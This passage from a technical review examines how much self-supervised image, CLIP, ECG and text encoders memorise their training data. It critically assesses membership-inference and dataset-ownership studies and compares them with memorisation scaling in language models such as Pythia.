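| Attack and study | Larger encoder | Different architecture | Longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| EncoderMI, Liu and colleagues, CIFAR10 | No test | No test | Accuracy rises |
| Reconstruction error, Li and colleagues, CIFAR10 | 72.7%, 82.0% and 88.7% with 86, 307 and 632 million parameters | No test | From 52.1% at 100 epochs to 72.7% at 500 |
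| EncoderMI, Sun and colleagues, CIFAR100, third version of MoCo | From 74.7% with ResNet18 to 94.6% with ResNet50 | 62.2% with ViT-Small | No test |
| Network reading the feature vector, same study and encoders | From 75.5% with ResNet18 to 95.3% with ResNet50 | 78.8% with ViT-Small | No test |

For masked encoders, accuracy rises by about 5 percentage points each time the parameter count doubles, and the increase is similar on all three data sets. Li and colleagues attribute the rise to over-parameterisation. Their largest encoder had over 10,000 parameters per training image, so the trend may not hold for encoders with a few parameters per image.

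The trend also depends on the attacker's decoder. The figures in the table are for a shadow decoder with eight layers, the same number as the target's decoder. With 12 layers, accuracy was 82.9% for the 307-million-parameter encoder and 76.8% for the 632-million-parameter one. The larger of these two also had the lower accuracy with 10 layers. The smallest encoder remained the hardest to attack. Attack accuracy depends on how well the attack fits the encoder as well as on how much the encoder memorised, so the increase from 307 to 632 million parameters is weaker evidence that memorisation grows with size than the table suggests.

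In Sun and colleagues' experiments, the effect of size depends strongly on the training method. With MoCo v3, moving from a ResNet18 to a ResNet50, which has roughly twice as many parameters, adds about 20 points to the attacks' scores. With MoCo v2, EncoderMI gains only 3.5 points and the network reading the feature vector gains 13. With MoCo v1, all attacks stay near 50%. A ResNet50 also outputs four times as many numbers as a ResNet18, which gives the attacker more information even if the encoder has memorised no more. A ViT-Small is much harder to attack than a ResNet50, although it has about as many parameters.

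Sun and colleagues conclude that encoders with better features leak more. Feature quality and leakage often rise together, but the paper's figures show that either can change without the other. A ResNet18 classified new images from their nearest neighbours about equally well with the second and third versions of MoCo (52.3% and 52.1%), but EncoderMI's accuracy rose from 59% to 75%. With a ViT-Small, moving from the first version of MoCo to the second improved classification by 9 percentage points but did not make EncoderMI more accurate.

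### Single images and public encoders

Two studies have tested their attacks on encoders that other organisations released. In both, the training images and the new ones differed in ways unrelated to training.

Liu and colleagues tested EncoderMI on OpenAI's CLIP, which trained on 400 million image-caption pairs. OpenAI did not publish the pairs, so the researchers collected 2,000 pictures from Google and Flickr that CLIP might have trained on. For non-members, they joined two pictures side by side to make images that CLIP could not have seen. EncoderMI separated the two groups with an accuracy of 66% to 75%. This result could come from the joining alone, because a random crop of a joined picture may show only one half. Two crops can then show entirely different scenes, and their representations would be less similar in any encoder. Some of the supposed members may also not have been in the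 training set.

Sun and colleagues' attack, LpLA, told training images from new ones with up to 78% accuracy on official MoCo encoders. The training images came from ImageNet and the new ones from CIFAR100, whose images are only 32 pixels wide, so LpLA may just have told tiny pictures from ordinary photographs. A convincing test would use new photographs collected in the same way as the training set. Gomez tested CLIP models that way, and the attack barely beat guessing on the larger data sets.

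### Why whole data sets are easier

An effect that is far too small to identify one image can still be clear across thousands. Suppose an encoder gives members a score that is higher on average by $\delta$, and that scores within each group have a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If someone compares $n$ members with $n$ non-members, the difference between the two averages, measured in standard errors, is expected to be

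$$z=\frac{\delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2/n}}$$

If $\delta$ is a twentieth of $\sigma$ and the scores follow bell curves, the best guess about one image is right only 51% of the time. With 10,000 images in each group, however, $z$ is about 3.5. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about once in 4,000 to 5,000 tries. This probability is the p-value, and researchers commonly treat values below 0.05 as evidence of a real difference.

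*Dataset Inference for Self-Supervised Models* applied this idea to encoders in 2022, mainly to help owners prove that someone had copied their encoder. The test splits the owner's training images into two parts and fits a statistical model (a mixture of bell curves) to the encoder's representations of the first part. It then checks whether representations of the second part fit that model better than representations of new images do. For an encoder trained on ImageNet, the p-value was about $6\times10^{-14}$. Copies made by training a new encoder on its outputs gave p-values below 0.001, so the test could still detect the original training images' influence in the copies. Two encoders trained on other data gave p-values of 0.08 and 0.54.

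Pooling images also magnifies every other difference between the groups. The official training and test images of SVHN, the house-number data set, differ systematically, so the researchers mixed them and drew new groups before testing. Otherwise, the test could have flagged an encoder that had never trained on the data. The researchers acknowledge that false positives remain possible. Even with perfectly matched groups, a threshold of 0.05 would produce one for about 1 in 20 encoders that had not trained on the data.

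Two methods from 2025 aim to show that an encoder trained on a particular public data set, a task known as dataset ownership verification. Xie, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Ownership Verification in Contrastive Pre-trained Models*, test how similar an encoder's outputs are for crops of one image, and how stable the similarity between different images is when both are cropped. They measure how much these values differ between the public images and a set the owner never released, then compare this difference with the one in a shadow encoder that did not train on the public images. If the difference arises only because the public images are easier, both encoders should show it.

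The best evidence for this method comes from randomly splitting CIFAR10's training images in half and treating one half as the protected data set. For ten types of encoder, the p-value was 0.03 or lower whenever the protected half was in the training data, and at least 0.29 when the encoder had trained only on the other half. The halves are random samples of the same collection, so a difference in content can't explain the result. (A similar experiment on ImageNette, a ten-category subset of ImageNet, is harder to assess because the paper prints the same p-values for both data sets. They agree with its summary figures for CIFAR10 but not with those for ImageNette.)

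On ten public encoders trained on ImageNet, the method gave p-values of about $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-4}$ using only 0.1% of the training images. Xie and colleagues also tried dataset inference on these encoders, and it detected none of them. One was a SimSiam encoder, the same type for which dataset inference had given a p-value of $6\times10^{-14}$ in 2022. The 2022 researchers had tuned their settings on the encoder they were testing, which may be why the result did not carry over.

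The new method also has an adjustable setting, a factor that enlarges positive differences. Xie and colleagues set it to 10,000 for CIFAR10, 1 for ImageNet and 0.1 for ImageNette, and say owners need to choose it for their own case. An owner who tried several values and reported the best one could accuse an innocent developer, so a fair test would fix the value in advance.

The method fails on MAE encoders, with p-values of 0.75 and 0.44. *Dataset Ownership Verification for Pre-trained Masked Models* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2025) introduced DOV4MM for masked encoders. It trains a decoder on part of the public data set to predict the representation of an image's hidden parts, then checks whether the decoder makes smaller errors on the rest of that data set than on private images. DOV4MM gave p-values of 0.03 or lower for all 14 ImageNet encoders tested. In the paper's smaller experiments,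 a version of PartCrop adapted to whole data sets detected none of the encoders trained on the public data set and wrongly flagged most of the others. These results give little evidence about how well PartCrop works on single images, its intended use.

The innocent cases for DOV4MM used other protected data sets, such as Food101, a collection of food photographs. If public and private images were alike, the p-values in these cases should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, but 40 of the 42 were above 0.9. The private images in these data sets seem to have been slightly easier, which makes false accusations less likely. A data set with the opposite imbalance could produce false accusations. The main experiments don't include an encoder trained without ImageNet and tested for it, which would show whether ImageNet has such an imbalance.

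Neither method gives much evidence about whether larger encoders memorise more. Contrastive ViT-Small and ViT-Base encoders have p-values of the same order of magnitude. With DOV4MM, going from ViT-Base to ViT-Large lowers the p-value from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-6}$ for MAE and leaves it at $10^{-3}$ for iBOT, another masked method. A p-value also depends on the number of images and how much their scores vary, so it is a poor measure of how much an encoder has memorised.

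### What early stopping achieves

The simplest defence is to stop training sooner. Liu and colleagues found that as training went on, an encoder represented augmented copies of training images more similarly and copies of other images less similarly. Stopping before this gap widened further lowered the attack's accuracy, but also the accuracy of a classifier built on the encoder. They plot this trade-off but don't list the values, so its exact size is unknown.

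For masked encoders, training length matters about as much as size. In Li and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR10, training for 500 epochs instead of 200 raised attack accuracy by 16.5 points, while going from the smallest encoder to the largest raised it by 16. At 100 epochs, the attack was barely better than guessing. Li and colleagues do not report how useful the encoders were at each stage. In Wang and colleagues' MAE run, the encoder's accuracy levelled off while SSLMem kept rising, which suggests that stopping earlier can sometimes limit memorisation with little loss of accuracy.

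Stopping training when accuracy levels off does not remove the evidence of training that a whole data set provides. Xie and colleagues stopped contrastive training once accuracy had not improved noticeably for 15 epochs. For a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR10, this raised the p-value from $10^{-12}$ to 0.01. The evidence was much weaker, but the p-value was still below the usual threshold. With the same waiting period, DOV4MM's p-value for a ViT-Large trained with MAE rose only from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-4}$, and the value for a ViT-Base stayed at $10^{-5}$.

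## Does the pattern hold beyond image encoders?

Encoders for image-caption pairs, heart signals and text also appear to retain information about their training examples. It is harder to tell whether larger encoders retain more, because few studies of these encoders compare model sizes, and some that compare sizes also change the architecture. The best measurements of how memorisation varies with model size come from generative language models, which produce text instead of vectors.

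### Image-caption pairs and wrong captions

CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder together, bringing each picture's representation close to that of its own caption and pushing it away from those of other captions. Memorisation can therefore affect the link between a picture and its caption, and a measure designed for one encoder would partly miss this effect.

CLIPMem, the score that Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, measures this link. For a model $f$, an image $I$ and its caption $T$, it starts from an alignment score:

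$$A(f,I,T)=\mathrm{sim}\big(f_{\text{img}}(I),f_{\text{txt}}(T)\big)-\mathbb{E}_{t}\,\mathrm{sim}\big(f_{\text{img}}(I),f_{\text{txt}}(t)\big)-\mathbb{E}_{i}\,\mathrm{sim}\big(f_{\text{img}}(i),f_{\text{txt}}(T)\big)$$

Here $t$ and $i$ are captions and images from unrelated pairs that the model did not train on. If training used augmentations, the first term is an average over them. CLIPMem is the difference in this score between a model $f$ trained with the pair and a model $g$ trained without it:

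$$\mathrm{CLIPMem}(I,T)=A(f,I,T)-A(g,I,T)$$

As an invented example, the model trained on a pair might give it a similarity of 0.40, and give unrelated captions and images 0.05 each. Its alignment score would be 0.40 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.30. If the other model gives the pair 0.30 and unrelated captions and images 0.06 each, its score is 0.18. The scores differ by 0.12, of which 0.10 comes from the pair's higher similarity and 0.02 from the lower similarity to unrelated examples. As with SSLMem, the published scores are these differences divided by their range.

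To test the effect of wrong captions, Wang and colleagues took the COCO pairs they had used to train CLIP for 100 epochs, shuffled the captions of 500 of the 5,000 candidates, and trained another model. The shuffled pairs had an average memorisation score of 0.586, and the other candidates averaged 0.440. The average without any shuffling was 0.438, so the wrong captions hardly affected the memorisation of correct pairs.

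A shuffled caption is like the label "toaster" on a picture of a cat, because a model can match it to the picture only by training on that pair. But correctly captioned pairs still score about three quarters as high as shuffled ones. With 100 passes over a small data set, the model evidently memorised a good deal about ordinary pairs too.

The highest-scoring pairs in the unshuffled data also tend to have poor captions or unusual pictures. One caption reads "I am unable to see an image above", presumably an annotator's complaint. The lowest-scoring pairs have clear subjects and precise captions, such as a yellow and blue fire hydrant surrounded by leaves.

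CLIP therefore has something in common with both supervised and self-supervised networks. Captions work partly like labels, and CLIP tends to memorise miscaptioned images much as a supervised network memorises mislabelled ones. Wang and colleagues found a similar mixture when they measured how strongly single neurons respond to single training examples. In CLIP's early layers, neurons mostly respond to groups of examples, as in a supervised network. In its later layers, neurons are more selective for single examples than in a self-supervised network, but less selective than in a supervised one.

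### Does the text encoder memorise more?

Wang and colleagues conclude that CLIP memorises more in its text encoder than in its image encoder. They applied SSLMem to each encoder separately and report average scores of 0.209 for text and 0.168 for images.

These two figures are hard to compare because the image augmentations were crops of the same photograph, while the text augmentations were five captions that different people had written for it, which can vary much more in content. SSLMem depends on the choice of augmentations even within one encoder, so the difference of 0.041 could come from the measurement. The paper also contradicts itself by giving 0.209 as the image encoder's score when it compares CLIP with DINO, so at least one of the figures must be mislabelled.

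In a further experiment, using five captions per picture instead of one lowered CLIPMem from 0.438 to 0.423, and using five artificially generated pictures per caption lowered it to 0.424. But the researchers had removed 6,000 badly matched pairs before the run with generated pictures, which may account for part of the second drop. The experiment is compatible with a larger role for text but doesn't establish one.

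In 2026, Wang and colleagues used MultiMem to extend the comparison to models that also process sound and video. Text had the strongest influence on memorisation, followed by video, images and audio. The most memorised examples were those whose parts had little to do with each other, such as a sound, a picture and a text about different things. This supports the finding about captions, but the ranking of data types needs some caution. In the model that combined all four types, the images were frames from the same videos, so images and video carried much of the same information and their effects are hard to separate. Another model, AudioCLIP, learned from recordings of city sounds, so its results are a poor guide to encoders trained on speech.

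CLIP's image encoder and DINO also memorise different images. Wang and colleagues trained both on the same COCO pictures and compared each encoder's 500 highest-scoring images out of 5,000 candidates. Only 47 images were on both lists. Random selection would give about 50, so knowing which images DINO memorises doesn't help predict which ones CLIP's image encoder memorises. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference partly to captions, since CLIP can memorise a typical photograph if its caption is odd. Noise in the scores could also reduce the overlap.

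### A larger CLIP model

CLIPMem rose with model size in the one comparison Wang and colleagues made. A CLIP model based on ViT-Large averaged 0.457, compared with 0.438 for one based on ViT-Base and trained on the same data with the same settings.

The larger image encoder has about 3.5 times as many parameters, which makes the slope

$$\frac{0.457-0.438}{\log_{10}3.5}\approx 0.035$$

per tenfold increase in parameters. This is close to the 0.044 for SimCLR encoders on CIFAR10, although the scores are different and the calculation leaves out CLIP's text encoder. The larger model was also more accurate, at 67.0% instead of 63.1% with a linear probe on ImageNet. CLIP therefore has the same problem as the image encoders, that a small rise in memorisation coincides with better learning. And because the paper has no error margins for these two CLIPMem scores, the difference of 0.019 could be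 noise.

### Inferring a picture's objects from its caption

A CLIPMem score does not tell us what someone could learn about a training picture. The déjà vu test for CLIP does, by using a training caption to infer which objects are in the picture. Kokhlikyan and colleagues run it as follows:

1. Compute the representation of a training caption with CLIP's text encoder.
2. Find the 10 captions with the closest representations in a separate public collection.
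3. Use the objects in the pictures that belong to those 10 captions as predictions.
4. Compare the predictions with the objects that an automatic detector finds in the training picture.

They repeat the test with GTE, a general text-embedding model, in place of CLIP's text encoder. GTE can stand in for the reference model because it finds captions with similar meanings but did not learn from the training pictures. For example, if a caption mentions a table full of fruit, both models should predict apples and oranges, which the test counts as correlation.

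Precision is the share of predicted objects that really are in the picture, and recall is the share of the picture's objects that the test predicts. The published gaps are not average differences in precision or recall. The precision gap is

$$\frac{\#\{\text{pairs where CLIP has higher precision}\}-\#\{\text{pairs where GTE has higher precision}\}}{\#\{\text{all pairs}\}}$$

and the recall gap has the same form. A precision gap of 0.07 could mean that CLIP does better on 30% of the pairs, GTE does better on 23%, and they tie on the rest. It is a net share of examples, much like the memorised group minus the misrepresented group in the original déjà vu test.

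Kokhlikyan and colleagues trained a CLIP model for 200 epochs on 40 million licensed image-caption pairs from the stock-photo company Shutterstock. They also tested a public model trained on the 15 million pairs of YFCC15M. When the test predicts ten objects per picture, both models have gaps of about 0.07. The older test, which trains a second CLIP model as the reference, gives a gap of about 0.06 for the Shutterstock model.

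In one striking case, a Shutterstock caption mentions only a flag of Saudi Arabia and travel accessories on a white background. The test recovered 29 of the 31 objects in the picture with CLIP, but only one with GTE. The precision was 0.58, so roughly four in ten of the predicted objects were not in the picture. Someone running the test without the original picture would not know which predictions were correct.

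The gaps also depend heavily on the settings. The table gives precision and recall gaps for three versions of the test, with GTE as the reference throughout.

| Version of the test | Shutterstock model | YFCC15M model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 objects, 10 nearest captions | 0.068 and 0.064 | 0.071 and 0.071 |
| 10 objects, 10 nearest pictures | 0.081 and 0.074 | 0.143 and 0.142 |
| All objects, 100 nearest captions | 0.218 and 0.061 | 0.066 and 0.080 |

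The two models have similar results in the first row. In the second row, which compares the caption directly with public pictures, the YFCC15M model's gaps are nearly twice those of the Shutterstock model. In the third row, the Shutterstock model's precision gap is three times that of the YFCC15M model. This gap falls from 0.218 to 0.054 with a second CLIP model as the reference, so most of it probably reflects a poor match between CLIP and GTE rather than memorisation.

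The test shows that both models retain something about their training pairs, but it can't be used to rank the models. It also gives no evidence about the effect of size, because the models differ in architecture, data and training as well.

The first and third versions use only the text encoder, which has never processed a picture, so any detail it has memorised about one must have reached it through training. Releasing only CLIP's text encoder may therefore still reveal something about the training images.

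### Heart signals

Medical encoders raise a different concern, because a person's presence in the training set can itself be private. It may reveal that they visited a certain hospital or took part in a study of heart failure. In *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders*, Wang, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2026) tested whether this presence can be inferred from encoders trained on electrocardiograms (ECGs), which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. They are a different group from the one that developed SSLMem and CLIPMem.

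The experiments used five public collections of recordings, cut into ten-second windows, with separate encoders trained on each collection. Two of the four training methods, SimCLR and TS2Vec, were contrastive. TS2Vec is designed for time series. The other two methods were masked autoencoders, one with a convolutional network and one with a transformer. Each person contributes many similar windows, so the attacks combine the evidence from a person's windows to classify that person.

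One attack averages the representations of a person's windows and measures the distance to the five nearest people known to have been in the training set. Another computes a single score per window. For contrastive encoders, the score is how closely two augmentations of the window agree, and for masked encoders, it is the reconstruction error.

The table shows how often an attack ranks a random participant above a random outsider, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. The masked encoder in the table is the convolutional one.

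| Collection | Windows | SimCLR: representations | SimCLR: agreement | Masked: representations | Masked: reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BUTQDB | 344,660 | 100% | 91% | 75% | 94% |
| CHFDB | 215,177 | 100% | 58% | 71% | 76% |
| LTDB | 106,157 | 75% | 59% | 52% | 53% |
| MITDB | 20,017 | 68% | 64% | 55% | 56% |
| SHAREE | 2,296,925 | 69% | 64% | 58% | 49% |

TS2Vec also reached 100% on BUTQDB and CHFDB with representations. For both contrastive methods, representations were a better signal than agreement on all five collections. For masked encoders, reconstruction error was the better signal in eight of the ten combinations of encoder and collection. This matches the image results, where an attack based on agreement failed on masked encoders and one based on reconstruction worked. So a hospital would reveal less in most of these cases if it shared a masked autoencoder's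 encoder without the decoder or its error scores.

The perfect scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because the outsiders came from other collections. Those collections used different devices and sampling rates, from 128 to 1,000 measurements per second, which the researchers converted to a common rate. An encoder may place recordings from the same device close together whether or not it trained on them. The attack would then detect which collection a recording came from, rather than whether the person's data was used in training. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem but argue that recognising the institution is a privacy risk too.

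The CHFDB results suggest that this happened to some extent. If training on these people had changed how the encoder treats their signals, agreement between augmentations should also have been a good clue, as it was for contrastive image encoders. Agreement gave only 58%, while representations gave 100%. A useful control would be an encoder trained on none of the collections. If it also separated CHFDB from the others perfectly, the result would not be due to memorisation.

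The tests also appear to have been very small. For the attack on representations, the published detection rates are all multiples of one seventh for BUTQDB and CHFDB and of one third for LTDB, which suggests seven test participants in each of the first two collections and three in the last. The paper reports these detection rates at a false-positive rate of 1%, but if the tests included equally few outsiders, a single false alarm would raise the false-positive rate far above 1%.

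Wang and colleagues say that leakage is strongest in small cohorts. The results from the larger collections are consistent with this, but those from LTDB are not. LTDB has half as many windows as CHFDB and apparently fewer people, yet the attacks worked less well on it. Differences between the recordings may matter more than the number of participants. The comparison covers training methods and collections, not encoder sizes, so it does not show whether larger encoders memorise more.

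### Text encoders

BERT is a text encoder that learns by predicting hidden words from the words around them, much as a masked autoencoder predicts hidden patches. In *Inside the Black Box* (2024), Xin, Li and colleagues attacked public versions of BERT and three similar models, ALBERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. Their attacker sees only the outputs of a model fine-tuned from the encoder, for example to sort news by topic. The attacker also knows 30,000 of the pre-training texts and trains a small network to distinguish the outputs for these texts from the outputs for others.

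When the attack on BERT identified a text as pre-training data, it was right about 77% of the time if the model had been fine-tuned to classify texts, and about 87% if it had been fine-tuned to find names or answer questions. But the pre-training texts came from Wikipedia and a collection of books, while the other texts came from sources such as film reviews, so the attack might have detected the type of text rather than whether BERT had been trained on it.

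As a check, Xin and colleagues had GPT-3.5 paraphrase training texts and used the paraphrases as non-members. Precision for BERT's classification tasks fell to between 57% and 63%, which suggests that much of the original success came from differences between the sources. Precision remained high for names (83%) and question answering (91%).

The paraphrases may not be a fair control either. In the paper's printed examples, several training texts are in lower case with little punctuation, while their paraphrases have capital letters and full stops. A model that finds names labels every word, so its output could reflect these formatting differences. The study is decent evidence that fine-tuning does not erase all traces of pre-training data, but the 83% and 91% may overstate how well the attack detects membership.

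The closest experiment to a comparison by size is in *Membership Inference Attack Susceptibility of Clinical Language Models* (Jagannatha, Rawat and Yu, 2021), which continued the training of three public models on hospital notes. It measured leakage as the attack's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate, so guessing gives zero. Leakage was lowest for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, at around 2%, and highest for GPT2, which generates text, at up to 7%. It generally rose with each epoch.

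Even 7% is a weak signal. It corresponds to 53.5% accuracy on equal numbers of members and non-members, far below what EncoderMI achieved on small image encoders. But these models trained for only three epochs, on hundreds of millions of words and word fragments.

The result for GPT2 is weak evidence about size, because GPT2 was trained to predict the next word and BERT to predict hidden ones. Jagannatha and colleagues conclude that models trained on hidden words leak less. BERT and DistilBERT are a better comparison because both predict hidden words, and BERT, which has more layers, leaked more. But DistilBERT had originally learned by imitating BERT, so the two models began the hospital training from different starting points. One pair of models with such small leakages is weak support for an effect of size.

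Combining texts made the attacks stronger, as it does for images. When Jagannatha and colleagues averaged the model's errors over all the notes from a patient or a hospital stay, they found more leakage than for single passages. A patient with many notes in the training data could therefore be easier to detect than any one of those notes.

### Language models from 70 million to 405 billion parameters

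The effect of model size on memorisation is much easier to study in generative language models, because researchers can check directly whether a model reproduces its training text. The Pythia models are especially useful because they range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and were trained on the same texts in the same order. This removes several of the differences that complicate the encoder studies.

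Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, count a sequence as memorised if the model receives 32 tokens (words or parts of words) from the training data and then produces the next 32 exactly. They divide the memorised sequences into three groups:

- **Recited** sequences occur at least six times in the training data, such as software licences and Bible verses.
- **Reconstructed** sequences follow an obvious pattern, such as a repeated phrase or a series of rising numbers. A model could complete them without having trained on them.
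- **Recollected** sequences are the rest, which are neither frequent nor obviously predictable.

The number of memorised sequences rose with model size in all three groups, but recollection grew fastest. It made up 4.49% of the memorised sequences in the 70-million-parameter model and 11.34% in the 12-billion-parameter one. Since the total also grew, the number of recollected sequences must have grown more than 2.5-fold. Reconstruction barely increased, probably because even the smallest model had learned to continue simple patterns.

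Some of the recollected text may be less rare than the definition suggests. Prashanth and colleagues found that it often consists of legal or religious passages, which they suspect are slight variations on common texts. The growth of this group shows that larger models reproduce more text that has few exact copies in the training data, though some of that text may have many near-copies there.

The same change occurs during training. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the share of recollected sequences rose as training went on, and the share of recited sequences fell. More exposure to frequently repeated text therefore can't explain all of the added memorisation.

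*Democratizing AI* found its jump in memorisation at 70 billion parameters by training existing Llama models further on Wikipedia articles. The models processed separate groups of 200 articles once, four times or six times, and a control group not at all. An article counted as memorised if the model reproduced its last 50 tokens exactly. The two 70-billion-parameter models memorised about 5% of the articles after one pass, and 47% and 67% after six. The models with 1 to 13 billion parameters memorised under 1% even after six passes.

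This looks like a threshold between 13 and 70 billion parameters, but a strict test can make a gradual improvement look sudden. Suppose that a model gets each token right with the same probability, independently of the others. The chance of getting all 50 right is that probability to the power of 50:

| Chance of getting one token right | Chance of getting all 50 right |
|---|---|
| 90.0% | 0.5% |
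| 94.2% | 5% |
| 98.5% | 47% |
| 99.2% | 67% |

Real tokens are not independent, and some articles are easier than others. Still, the calculation shows that raising per-token accuracy from 90% to 99% could take a model from memorising almost no articles to memorising most of them. A measure that gave credit for partly correct endings might show a much smoother rise with model size.

The single pass was probably not the models' first exposure to the articles either, since the newer Llama models were originally trained on data that included Wikipedia. The 70-billion-parameter models could not recite the control articles, but the extra pass may have strengthened traces left by the original training. The largest model (405 billion parameters) had memorised over 10% of the control articles before the experiment began. It then memorised new articles more slowly than the 70-billion-parameter models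 did. *Democratizing AI* attributes the slower rate to using the same training settings for every model size, so it is unclear how much those settings also affected the other comparisons.

### From generated text to vectors

The Pythia results are good evidence that extra parameters can increase memorisation when the data and their order stay the same. This makes it more plausible that larger encoders also memorise more. The Pythia percentages can't be compared with encoder scores, because they are based on exact reproductions, whereas SSLMem and CLIPMem measure changes in distance or similarity, so a rise in SSLMem from 0.315 to 0.350 can't be translated into a number of memorised images.

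The three groups of sequences have rough counterparts in encoders. Reconstruction resembles correlation in the déjà vu test, and a good reference model removes it from the score. Recitation depends on repeated examples, which leave-one-out measures largely miss. Most of the text that Pythia models memorise is recitation, so a measure like SSLMem would probably miss most of it. Recollection is the closest match to what SSLMem is meant to detect, and it grew fastest with model size.

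Language models also differ from image encoders in which layers developers keep. Developers discard an image encoder's projector after training, which removes whatever the projector memorised. A language model needs its final layers to produce words, so anything it has memorised there remains available to users.

Tests based on the training loss are also harder to apply to encoders than to language models. A language model's loss on a text directly measures how well it predicts that text. Kokhlikyan and colleagues point out that loss-based tests may fail for methods like DINO, where the student learns to match a teacher that keeps changing, so training does not simply minimise a fixed loss.

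A user can prompt a language model with a few words and receive a long passage. With an encoder, an attacker needs part of the training example, such as a background crop or a caption, and a collection of other examples to interpret the resulting vector. Even then, the attacker usually recovers an object's name or a list of likely objects rather than the original picture.

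## Why would a larger encoder memorise more?

A larger encoder has more capacity to store details. It may also fit unusual images better, or need to see an image fewer times to store it. Each explanation has some support, but most of the evidence comes from language models and from classifiers trained with labels. None of them fully explains why SSLMem rises slightly with encoder size, because even the small encoders in the SSLMem experiments seem to have had unused capacity.

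### How much room is there per image?

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated how much information a language model can store. They trained small transformers on sequences of 64 random tokens, each with 2,048 possible values. Each sequence contains 704 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Random sequences have no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by storing something about them. The better it predicts a sequence, the fewer bits it takes to record that sequence with the model's help. Morris and colleagues count the bits saved as memorised.

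Models with enough capacity stored small data sets completely. With larger sets, the total levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, in models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters. If image encoders had the same capacity, an encoder with 25 million parameters, about the size of a ResNet50, could store this much about each of ImageNet's 1.28 million images:

$$\frac{3.6\times 25{,}000{,}000}{1{,}280{,}000}\approx 70\ \text{bits}$$

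Singling out one image from the collection takes $\log_2(1{,}280{,}000)\approx 20$ bits, so there would be room for more than three times that. An encoder with 1 billion parameters and 142 million training images, roughly like the largest DINOv2 model, would have about 25 bits per image and need 27. (With that model's actual 1.1 billion parameters, the capacity comes to 28 bits, so the two figures are practically equal.)

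The capacity estimate is uncertain. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, also trained transformers on random sequences but found only 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter. They counted a sequence as memorised only if a model predicted at least 90% of its bits correctly. Their 12-layer models processed about 50 million sequences in training, counting repeats, compared with about 2 billion for Morris and colleagues' models. Both differences could have lowered their estimate.

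The table applies both estimates to encoders from earlier sections, counting only the backbone's parameters.

| Encoder and training set | Bits per image at 3.6 per parameter | Bits per image at 0.5 to 1 per parameter | Bits to single out one image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet9, 45,000 CIFAR10 images | 130 | 18 to 37 | 15 |
| Wide ResNet50, 45,000 CIFAR10 images | 5,500 | 770 to 1,530 | 15 |
| 25 million parameters, ImageNet | 70 | 10 to 20 | 20 |
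| 1 billion parameters, 142 million images | 25 | 3.5 to 7 | 27 |
| DINOv3, 1.7 billion images | 15 | 2 to 4 | 31 |

Memorisation in the déjà vu sense takes far less information than storing a picture in full, which none of these encoders could do for all its training pictures. Naming one of 1,000 categories takes about 10 bits, and fewer if the background already rules out most of them. An uncompressed ImageNet photograph at the usual input size of 224 by 224 pixels takes about 1.2 million bits.

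An encoder also doesn't have to divide its capacity equally among its training images. With 3.6 billion bits, the 1-billion-parameter encoder could store roughly 250 bits about each image in a tenth of the set and nothing about the rest. A low average therefore doesn't rule out strong memorisation of some images.

Morris and colleagues also tested how capacity per example affects membership inference. They trained two GPT-2 language models on real text in sequences of 64 tokens and inferred membership from the training loss. The table shows the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 0.5 for random guessing. The capacities per example follow from the models' sizes and the number of sequences.

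| Capacity per sequence | 124 million parameters | 1.56 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| About 300 bits | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| About 73 bits | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| About 33 bits | 0.53 | 0.55 |

One of the two models is more than twelve times the size of the other, but their scores are similar when the capacity per sequence is the same. A larger model leaks more only if its training set doesn't grow with it. If encoders behaved the same way, attacks would have moderate success against a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet and almost none against a DINOv2-sized encoder.

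There are good reasons to doubt that encoders memorise as much per parameter as language models do. A language model is trained to reproduce every token, whereas an encoder trained to match two views of an image should ignore whatever differs between them. Augmentation also means that the encoder rarely processes the same picture twice. Real images share patterns that random tokens lack, so an encoder uses much of its capacity for general features. Finally, the estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter comes from transformers trained for a million steps, while the largest encoders make relatively few passes over their data.

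### Does capacity explain the measured differences?

Capacity should matter most when a network has little left. In the SSLMem size comparisons, the encoders trained on only 45,000 images. Even the ResNet9 had more than the 15 bits per image needed to distinguish each image from the others, and the ResNet18 had roughly 900 bits per image by Morris and colleagues' estimate. If capacity only limited how much a network could memorise, making these networks larger should have changed little.

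This doesn't rule out capacity, because 15 bits may not be enough to align every augmentation of an unusual picture. A CIFAR10 image has about 25,000 bits before compression, and the experiments don't show how many of them an encoder needs. But the ratio of parameters to images alone does not predict the rise in memorisation from ResNet18 to Wide ResNet50.

The evidence for capacity limits is clearer in networks that have to memorise. Attri and Guth trained convolutional classifiers of eight widths on CIFAR10 with random labels. Under their standard settings, the width needed grew roughly as the number of images to the power of 0.4, so a network needed about three times the width to fit 16 times as many images. That is about nine times as many parameters, because the parameter count grows roughly with the square of the width. Larger image networks can therefore store more, but these networks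 had labels to memorise and were trained without augmentations.

Encoder size affects memorisation even in masked training, which uses no labels. In *On Data Scaling in Masked Image Modeling*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained encoders with 49 million to 1.06 billion parameters to predict the missing pixels in pictures with 60% of their area hidden. They used subsets of ImageNet as well as larger sets. When large encoders trained for a long time on small subsets, their loss fell a lot on training images but rose on new ones. This happened even with half of ImageNet.

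The encoders' usefulness also changed. The next table shows how well three of them separated objects in new scenes after fine-tuning on ADE20K, a set of labelled scenes. The score is the average overlap between predicted and true regions, in percent. The shorter training ran for 125,000 steps and the longer for 500,000.

| Parameters | 10% of ImageNet, shorter training | 10% of ImageNet, longer training | All of ImageNet, shorter training | All of ImageNet, longer training |
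|---|---|---|---|---|
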